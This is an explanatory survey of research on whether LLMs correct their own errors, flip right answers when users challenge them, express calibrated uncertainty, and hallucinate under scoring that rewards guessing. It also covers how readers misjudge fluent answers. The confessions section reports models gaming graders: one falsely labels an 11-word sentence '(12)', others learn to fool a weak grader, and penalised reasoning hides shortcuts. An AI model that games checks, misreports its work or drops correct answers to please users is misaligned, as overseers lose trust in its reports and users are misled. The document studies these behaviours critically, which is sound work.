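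Stav and colleagues also examined 23 kinds of task from another benchmark and had two LLMs rate how easy each was to check. Revision tended to help more on tasks that were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). It raised scores by 12.7 points on arithmetic with dates and times but lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations. A model can redo a sum and compare the results, but it can't prove by calculation that one film is the best suggestion. In the word-association game Codenames, which also lacks a single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns, and its score fell.

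The gain on logic puzzles may come partly from better instructions. The revision prompt told the model to check each condition one by one, while the first prompt only asked for a solution that satisfied them all. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in the writing task. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompt revealed no new facts about the puzzle, but they didn't test whether the same instruction in the first prompt, or a majority vote, would have worked as well. Whether the gain came from the instructions hardly matters to someone who just wants a correct solution, but it matters more for the claim that models notice their own errors.

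### Checkers outside the model

When a computer can check the result of a task, the model doesn't have to evaluate its own work. In programming, for example, the computer runs the model's code against a set of tests and returns any failures as error messages, and the model revises the code until the tests pass. In mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

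The checker signals when to stop revising, as the hidden answer key did in the early experiments. Unlike the answer key, tests are legitimate help, because a programmer can write them without knowing the finished program and they remain available when the system is in use. Once a program passes, the system leaves it unchanged, so revision can't ruin it. Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback. AI systems in 2026 do very well with such feedback and can write research-level proofs that pass a proof checker. They may produce many failed attempts first, but the checker rejects those before anyone relies on them.

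This protection extends only to what the checker covers. Code can pass its tests and still fail on a case nobody thought to test. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the original question.

Questions of fact seldom come with a test, so a system has to search for evidence instead. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected trivia questions that four open models had answered wrongly twice, then gave each model one sentence from a relevant document. When the sentence contained the answer, the models corrected 90 of 111 errors. When it didn't, they corrected 20 of 330. Sentences without the answer also did harm, and in the worst case made a model abandon 70% of its right answers. A search result is therefore a poor substitute for a proof checker unless it contains the answer, which the system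 can't determine in advance.

### Asking "are you sure?"

A user's question "are you sure?" also comes from outside the model, but it contains no evidence about the answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models this question after each had answered 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. In a separate run, they replied "You are wrong!" to the same answers, including the correct ones.

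| Model | Right at first, out of 200 | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked whether it was sure, GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed in response to the same question but fell sharply when the model was told it was wrong. These models date from 2025, and their successors may react differently. The results show that a mild challenge can do more damage than a blunt one, and that neither a model's accuracy nor its maker's reputation is a good guide to how it will respond.

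When the user asked "Are you sure?", even the steadiest model's reply was weak evidence of whether its first answer was right. After the question, 167 of Gemini 3 Pro's 169 right answers were still right, but 24 of its 31 wrong answers were still wrong. If it gave the same wrong answer in those 24 cases, an answer it kept had about an 87% chance of being right, compared with 84.5% before the question. Across the four models, 77% to 91% of wrong answers stayed wrong.

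Whether a challenge helps on balance depends on three numbers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, sets them out in a simple rule. Let r be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes when challenged, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − r) × f − r × s

so a challenge helps only if r is below f / (f + s). For GPT-5.2 and "Are you sure?", f was 9% and s was 54%, which puts the break-even point at about 14%. At those rates, the question would help only on tasks where GPT-5.2 was nearly always wrong.

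The rule also means that challenges become riskier as models improve, because there are more right answers to lose. In one of Lee's tests, a small model, Qwen3-4B, fixed 49.6% of its wrong answers to science questions and made only 3.6% of its right ones wrong. The break-even point was 93.2% accuracy, so a model with the same rates that started out right 95% of the time would still lose accuracy.

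Lee's main finding is that the model corrects itself better when it can reason at greater length. On questions from a broad range of subjects, challenging Qwen3-4B's answers lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points when its replies were limited to 96 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. That drop was small enough to be due to chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, challenges raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The longer limit increased the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from 12.3% to 43.2%, and the share of right answers that it spoiled from 8.4% to 13.6%. Studies that force short replies may therefore make models look worse at correcting themselves than they are.

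Extra room to reason is less likely to help a model correct factual errors than arithmetic ones, because it can't work out a name it never learned. Tran asked a small open model 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right. When challenged without a suggested answer, the model gave up 71 of its right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. It corrected none when politely asked to answer again, two when the request was repeated over several turns, and none when asked in a new chat. The prompts asked for brief replies, which may have slightly reduced the number of corrections.

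When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of the same 81 errors, depending on the wording. But it also gave up 77 of its 119 right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. The model's agreement with an answer the user suggests may therefore be no evidence that the answer is right.

Larger models also abandon correct answers when shown a bad argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered a question correctly, then showed it a coherent case for a wrong option. With their reasoning modes switched off, seven models abandoned the right answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so in 23.4% of cases. The average rate rose by 7.1 percentage points when models were told they had written the argument in an earlier session. This fits Tsui's finding that models are less critical of errors in their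 own output.

Repeating a challenge doesn't make it more informative. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers kept telling GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, "You are wrong", and its accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% over ten turns.

### Apologies that change nothing

The tone of a reply may mislead users about whether the model has changed its claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice, and collected 32,340 replies. About 85% of the replies accommodated the user, for instance by praising the objection or agreeing with part of it, and 33% contained an explicit apology. The models kept the original claim intact in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of those without one, so an apology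 was only a slight sign that the claim had changed.

When a model apologised and kept its claim, the claim was usually correct, because about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were right. The 59% is therefore not a rate of repeated errors. However, the same words can accompany a correct answer, a repeated error or a new error. Models also apologised more often when the user's challenge was strong (42.4% of replies) than when it was mild (22.5%), although the strong challenges contained no better evidence.

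How firmly a model holds its position also varies with the task. In this study GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, the lowest rate of all 14 models, yet it gave up more than half of its right answers when Saadat and Nemzer asked whether it was sure. This is most likely because this study used easy factual questions or general advice, while Saadat and Nemzer used difficult mathematics, though the two teams also worded their challenges differently. A user who has seen a chatbot keep its answers when challenged on one subject can't safely assume that it will on another.

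A model can apologize without having detected a mistake. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) quotes one apology that begins "I apologize if my previous response was unclear", which would fit almost any complaint and doesn't identify a mistake or even concede that there was one. With a more specific apology, such as one that identifies the wrong figure and provides a new one, the user at least has something to check.

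A chatbot's apologies may keep people talking to it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates, found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement, while wrong or contradictory answers predicted disengagement. This is a correlation, and some of those apologies came with a real correction, which would be a good reason to stay. But a student who takes an apology as proof of a correction may use an answer that is still wrong.

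## Whether AI systems tell users when they are unsure or wrong

An apology comes only after a user objects, and a user who believes the answer has no reason to object. A warning helps more if it comes with the answer, like the flags in the shopkeeper's example. An LLM can give useful warnings only if its processing distinguishes doubtful answers from solid ones and its text reflects that difference.

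### How researchers get a confidence figure from a model

An LLM writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token that could come next. When a question has lettered options, researchers can use the probability of each letter as a measure of the model's confidence in that answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that these probabilities were well calibrated for large models on many kinds of multiple-choice question. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

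Confidence is harder to measure in free text because a model's probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability for one wording may therefore not mean that the model is unsure of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues got around this by showing the model an answer it had proposed, asking whether it was true or false, and measuring the probability of "True". This probability helped separate right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming, especially when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question. But models tended to rate their own answers as too plausible, which fits Tsui's later finding about errors in a model's own output.

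The same researchers trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. The predicted probability of success rose when the prompt included a relevant document, as it should. Models trained only on trivia could also partly distinguish the mathematics and programming questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. The models may also have learned, in part, how hard a question is for anyone.

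Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and see how often its answers conflict. If it gives seven different birthdays for someone in ten attempts, it is guessing, but a birthday it repeats every time may be either correct or a false date it learned in training.

Chatbot users normally see none of these figures. They can ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the percentage it gives is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) collected stated percentages from 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of the answers were right. Overconfidence was greatest on hard tests, and most models were underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, probably because difficulty affects their accuracy more than their confidence.

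To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, the five reasoning models gave an average estimate of 53.5% against a real chance of 54.2%, while the other six gave 66.5% against 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of them, gave nearly the same confidence however hard the question was.

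### How the wording loses information

A model can state high confidence in an answer even when its token probabilities indicate uncertainty. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several older models on 2,487 medical exam questions. The models typically stated a confidence of 90 to 100 out of 100, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When an answer was wrong, the probability was often spread over several options.

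*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports that GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model gave a high confidence score to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A nurse who relied only on the high-confidence answers would have been right 71% of the time, compared with 70% if they had relied on every answer.

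Most chatbot replies contain no percentages, so a model can express uncertainty only in phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a way to measure whether the wording conveys the model's uncertainty. Researchers estimate how likely each claim would seem to a reader from its wording alone, then compare that with how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If a model states without qualification that a treaty dates from 1743, but gives that year in only 60% of attempts, the wording conveys nearly 100% confidence and the gap is about 40 points.

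The score is 1 minus the average gap between the confidence a model's wording expresses and its internal confidence, with each level of internal confidence counting equally. A model whose wording always matched its internal confidence would score 1, and a model that worded everything as certain would score 0.5. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording is only a weak guide to their internal confidence.

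*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes faithful wording, which matches a model's confidence, from ordinary calibration, in which confidence matches accuracy. A model can be perfectly faithful and still unreliable, for example if it gives the same false date every time in firm words. Better wording can show users when a model is uncertain, but it can't warn them about errors the model makes confidently.

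### Why guessing pays

A model may guess instead of answering "I don't know", even when told to reply only if it knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace such false statements, known as hallucinations, to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the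 model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Developers could use the second stage, which turns this imitator into an assistant, to teach the model to decline such questions. The trouble, Kalai and colleagues argue, is that developers compete on tests that punish it for declining. Most of these tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

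p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

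Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 3 of the 30 right and scores 73. The second ranks higher, although it gave 27 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

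p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering scores better than "I don't know" only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline.

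The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the shopkeeper's LLM declines a question, the bookkeeper answers it for $60. If the shopkeeper accepts the LLM's answer unchecked, the expected loss is (1 − p) × $1,000. So an answer is better than "I don't know" only when p is above 94%, which is equivalent to a penalty of nearly 16 points. Someone choosing a film would want a much lower threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept that no test can match every user's losses, which is partly why they want the question to state the threshold.

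The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it shows only what the tests reward, not how much of the guessing in current models they cause. The guessing has at least one other plausible cause. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Improving how public tests are scored wouldn't change that preference.

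There is some evidence that this later training distorts confidence. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and much less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own models, but simply rescaling the probabilities largely corrected it on several tests. Their models, at least, seem to have kept much of the information about how likely their answers were to be right.

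### Knowing the answer and declining to guess

A few tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis released the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026 after removing the questions that had become too easy. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and refusals count as zero. This matches the rule Kalai and colleagues propose when the confidence threshold t is 0.5, although they would also state the threshold in the question.

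Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. In the remaining 9% of cases, it declined to answer or gave only a partial answer.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2, the model that answered the most questions correctly, this is 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each.

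A model's accuracy depends on what it knows, while its hallucination rate depends on how it handles questions whose answers it doesn't know. Teaching it more facts reduces the number of those questions but doesn't necessarily change how it handles the ones that remain.

Which of these matters more depends on the user. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Argon must therefore have answered no more than about 66% of the questions correctly, or its net score would have been in the top three. The table compares Fable 5.2 with Argon at that upper limit.

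| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon, at most 66% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 660 |
| Wrong | 120 | 14 |
| Declined or partial | 90 | 326 |
| Share of full answers that are wrong | 13% | 2% |

Fable 5.2 gives at least 130 more right answers than Argon, so someone who can easily check an answer might prefer it, but Argon would probably be safer for someone who will act on an answer without checking. A heavier penalty for wrong answers might also change the ranking. With 3 points deducted for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2's score would drop to 43, and Argon would overtake it if Argon's accuracy were above about 49%. This assumes both models would give the same answers if the instructions mentioned the heavier penalty, though a well-trained model should decline to answer more often.

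A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are reliable either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. If a model with that rate answered only 5 of 100 questions correctly, it would answer 7.6 of the other 95 incorrectly, and 60% of its answers would be false. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. The rate is also based on different questions for each model, because it covers only those the model failed to answer correctly, and these are likely to be harder for a model that knows more.

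### Confidence after a bad performance

People often judge their performance better once they have tried a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested whether chatbots do the same. It covered five tasks, from predicting American football results to trivia. In three of them, people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after the main round. They learned the right answers in a short practice round but got no feedback in the main one, so any improvement in their estimates had to come from the experience of answering.

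One of the three tasks was a drawing game with 20 sketches to identify. On average, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted it would get 10.0 right, got 0.9, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4. ChatGPT-4 got 12.5 right, about the same as the people, but raised its estimate from 13.2 to 16.1 after the task. People lowered theirs from 13.1 to 12.9, a little closer to their actual score of 12.4.

The most recent task, from March 2025, was a 30-question quiz about an unnamed university. The data weren't public, so nobody could look up the answers.

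| Average out of 30 | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

The study's results are more mixed than Bittel suggests in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account, which states that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both tasks where the researchers tested it, and an earlier Claude Sonnet's improved in one. People didn't always improve; in the trivia task, they began with a good estimate and ended with one that was too low.

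A model that misjudges its total score can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In the drawing game, Gemini's confidence in individual guesses had an AUC of 0.74, but this figure is uncertain because only about 28 of the 600 guesses were right. In the university quiz, all four models had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, not much better than chance (0.5), and the human AUC was 0.52.

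Cash and colleagues collected their data between November 2023 and March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of the models they tested. They argue that overconfidence persisted across the generations they tested, but their results don't show how a current reasoning model would do. For the tested models, a chatbot's assessment of its own work at the end of a long session was not a reliable check on that work.

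### What developers ask for

Developers' written rules are stricter than most of the tests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Right-or-wrong grading gives the last three the same score. The Model Spec also says models should express uncertainty when that uncertainty would or should affect what the user does.

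Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, the company asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also expects Claude to be honest about its mistakes, as a conscientious professional would be.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate suggests that a written rule isn't enough by itself to make a model tell users when it is unsure or wrong. The rate doesn't directly prove that the model broke the rule, because a test of factual recall may count a hedged wrong answer the same as any other wrong answer. A model could also follow the rule and still mislead people if it was confident in something false.

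Developers can also train models directly to admit uncertainty and mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses rewards to bring a model's expressed uncertainty into line with its internal confidence. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model grades the confession for honesty alone, and that grade has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing any of the reward for its main answer.

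In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, apparently to satisfy the grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of failures it left unconfessed must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in one case in five, for example, that share would be 22%.

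A model could learn to fool the confession grader as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, faking earns more reward on average. But in the confession, the model can point to the fake, which the confession grader can easily verify. Honesty earns more reward there as long as the grader accepts a true confession more often than a false one.

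In an experiment with a deliberately weak grader, a model got better at fooling the grader with its main answers as training went on, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The experiment involved counting words, where failures are easy to demonstrate, so the result may not carry over to tasks where they are less clear.

Grading the confession separately also avoids penalising a model for disclosing what it did. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning reduced its open discussion of shortcuts by 61%. Google does not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

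Confessions are better suited to catching cheating than ignorance. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may report honestly on what developers ask about but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about. OpenAI also describes the method as a proof of concept, mainly for monitoring models, and a model confesses only when separately instructed to. A model whose training data still has Francis as pope could name him as the current pope while following every instruction, and its confession would not reveal the error.

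## Why a fluent answer is taken for understanding

When a reply carries no warning, the reader has to judge it by other signs, such as how clear, detailed or friendly it is. People judged computer output this way long before LLMs existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English and is best known for imitating a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If someone typed "My boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA could answer, "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it found no keyword, it might answer, "Please go on."

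ELIZA contained no information about the world. Weizenbaum gave it the role of a therapist because therapists can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. Weizenbaum concluded that it was easy to create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgment. The evidence is anecdotal, and the secretary may have wanted privacy only because she had typed something personal. Still, she responded to ELIZA much as she might have to a person, even though she knew it was a program.

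In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried less about machines seizing power than about people overestimating how much their newest tools comprehend, and so giving them authority beyond their competence. He thought competence often exists without comprehension. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite understands the design.

When a person explains something well, it's sensible to infer that they understand it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) lists several abilities that tend to go together in someone who understands a task: doing it, explaining it, predicting what will happen, finding errors, and working out what would change under other conditions. The link is imperfect, but a plumber who can explain clearly why a boiler keeps losing pressure can probably fix it. In an LLM, one of these abilities doesn't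 guarantee the others. LLMs learn from a vast number of explanations people have written, so a good explanation from an LLM is weaker evidence that it can do the task than the same explanation from a person.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge from an answer's text whether it is right. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities but didn't show it to the participants.

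In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Share of answers right | AUC of model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers scored only slightly above the chance AUC of 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored much higher, so the models contained useful information that was missing from their explanations.

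Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which gave readers more wrong answers than they would normally see. But that doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly weren't clearly better at this. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

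The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference.

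People gave the lowest estimates when the model wrote that it was not sure and the highest when it wrote that it was sure. To simulate wording that matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the two happened to match. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, no group of participants saw only matched wording.

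But matched wording didn't improve people's own answers. In the exam experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's reply. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and got 51% of the questions right, against 52% for GPT-3.5. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better wording helped them tell which answers to doubt, but few of them knew enough to find a better one. They also couldn't ask an expert, so the experiment could not show how useful the doubt would be to someone who can.

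The explanations may have been more convincing because of how the models produced them. For the exam questions, the researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability and asked it to explain that answer, so the model was justifying an answer already chosen. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens whenever a model commits to an answer and then generates text that fits it. They also suggest that training on people's preferences favours long, persuasive explanations.

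All three models are now old, and reasoning models' explanations may contain better clues. People's tendency to take length as a sign of accuracy probably depends less on the model. Steyvers and colleagues point out that persuasion researchers found this tendency before LLMs existed, and that reviewers of scientific papers also find longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length adds no information.

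### From one right answer to the next question

Users also have to decide which questions to ask an LLM, and they often base this on how it answered earlier questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgments. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

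For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model called BERT could learn to predict the changes fairly well (AUC 0.81). BERT's predictions suggest that people change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%).

These patterns can mislead people because LLMs fail in unexpected places. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked footballers as they swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong: one who stuck a knife in a man's heart, or one who took away a son's games for skipping school. Almost anyone who has read Hume could answer the second question.

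A model can therefore be at least as good as another on every question and still give a higher share of wrong answers in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who recognises the first model's limits might ask it 100 arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. Someone who concludes that the second model can do any mathematics might ask it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and get 100 wrong answers out of 300. The second person also gets 200 right answers instead of 100, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

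To compare real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's performance. If b is the expected chance of a right answer, the score is b when the model is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong. A higher α penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. Setting α = 1 represents someone who will use the model if they think it is more likely right than wrong, while α = 99 represents someone who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

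GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). The researchers infer that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 misled people more than the others, because all eight scores at the 99% threshold were between 0.379 and 0.392 and the calculation used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The results suggest that people would have been too optimistic about all eight models, giving each, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

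These expectations are also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may learn where it tends to fail.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Examiners make a similar inference when they judge from a few answers how a person would answer many other questions. A person who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of questions a keystone. The paper defines a concept as a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct rule will answer without a mistake.

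A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every keystone question correctly but applies a different rule elsewhere. The name comes from the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about its choice, it correctly replied that the words didn't rhyme.

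The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

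The researchers doubled the error rate in the first row so that 1 would equal guessing, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. It then halves all three rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues report scaling only the first, so its figures of 20% for writing and editing are probably too low.

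The critique's more serious objection is that people can also memorise a definition without being able to use it, as many students have done to pass an exam. The researchers claim that no person would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about rhyme, and they describe other errors they think someone who understood the concept would not make. Their experiment shows that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could apply a concept. But they didn't give people the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better a guide a correct definition is for people. The critique's own guess is that people would probably make fewer errors than the models did.

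Some of the labels are also debatable. For the psychology questions, experts identified biases in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model could disagree with an expert about one of those posts and still understand the concept.

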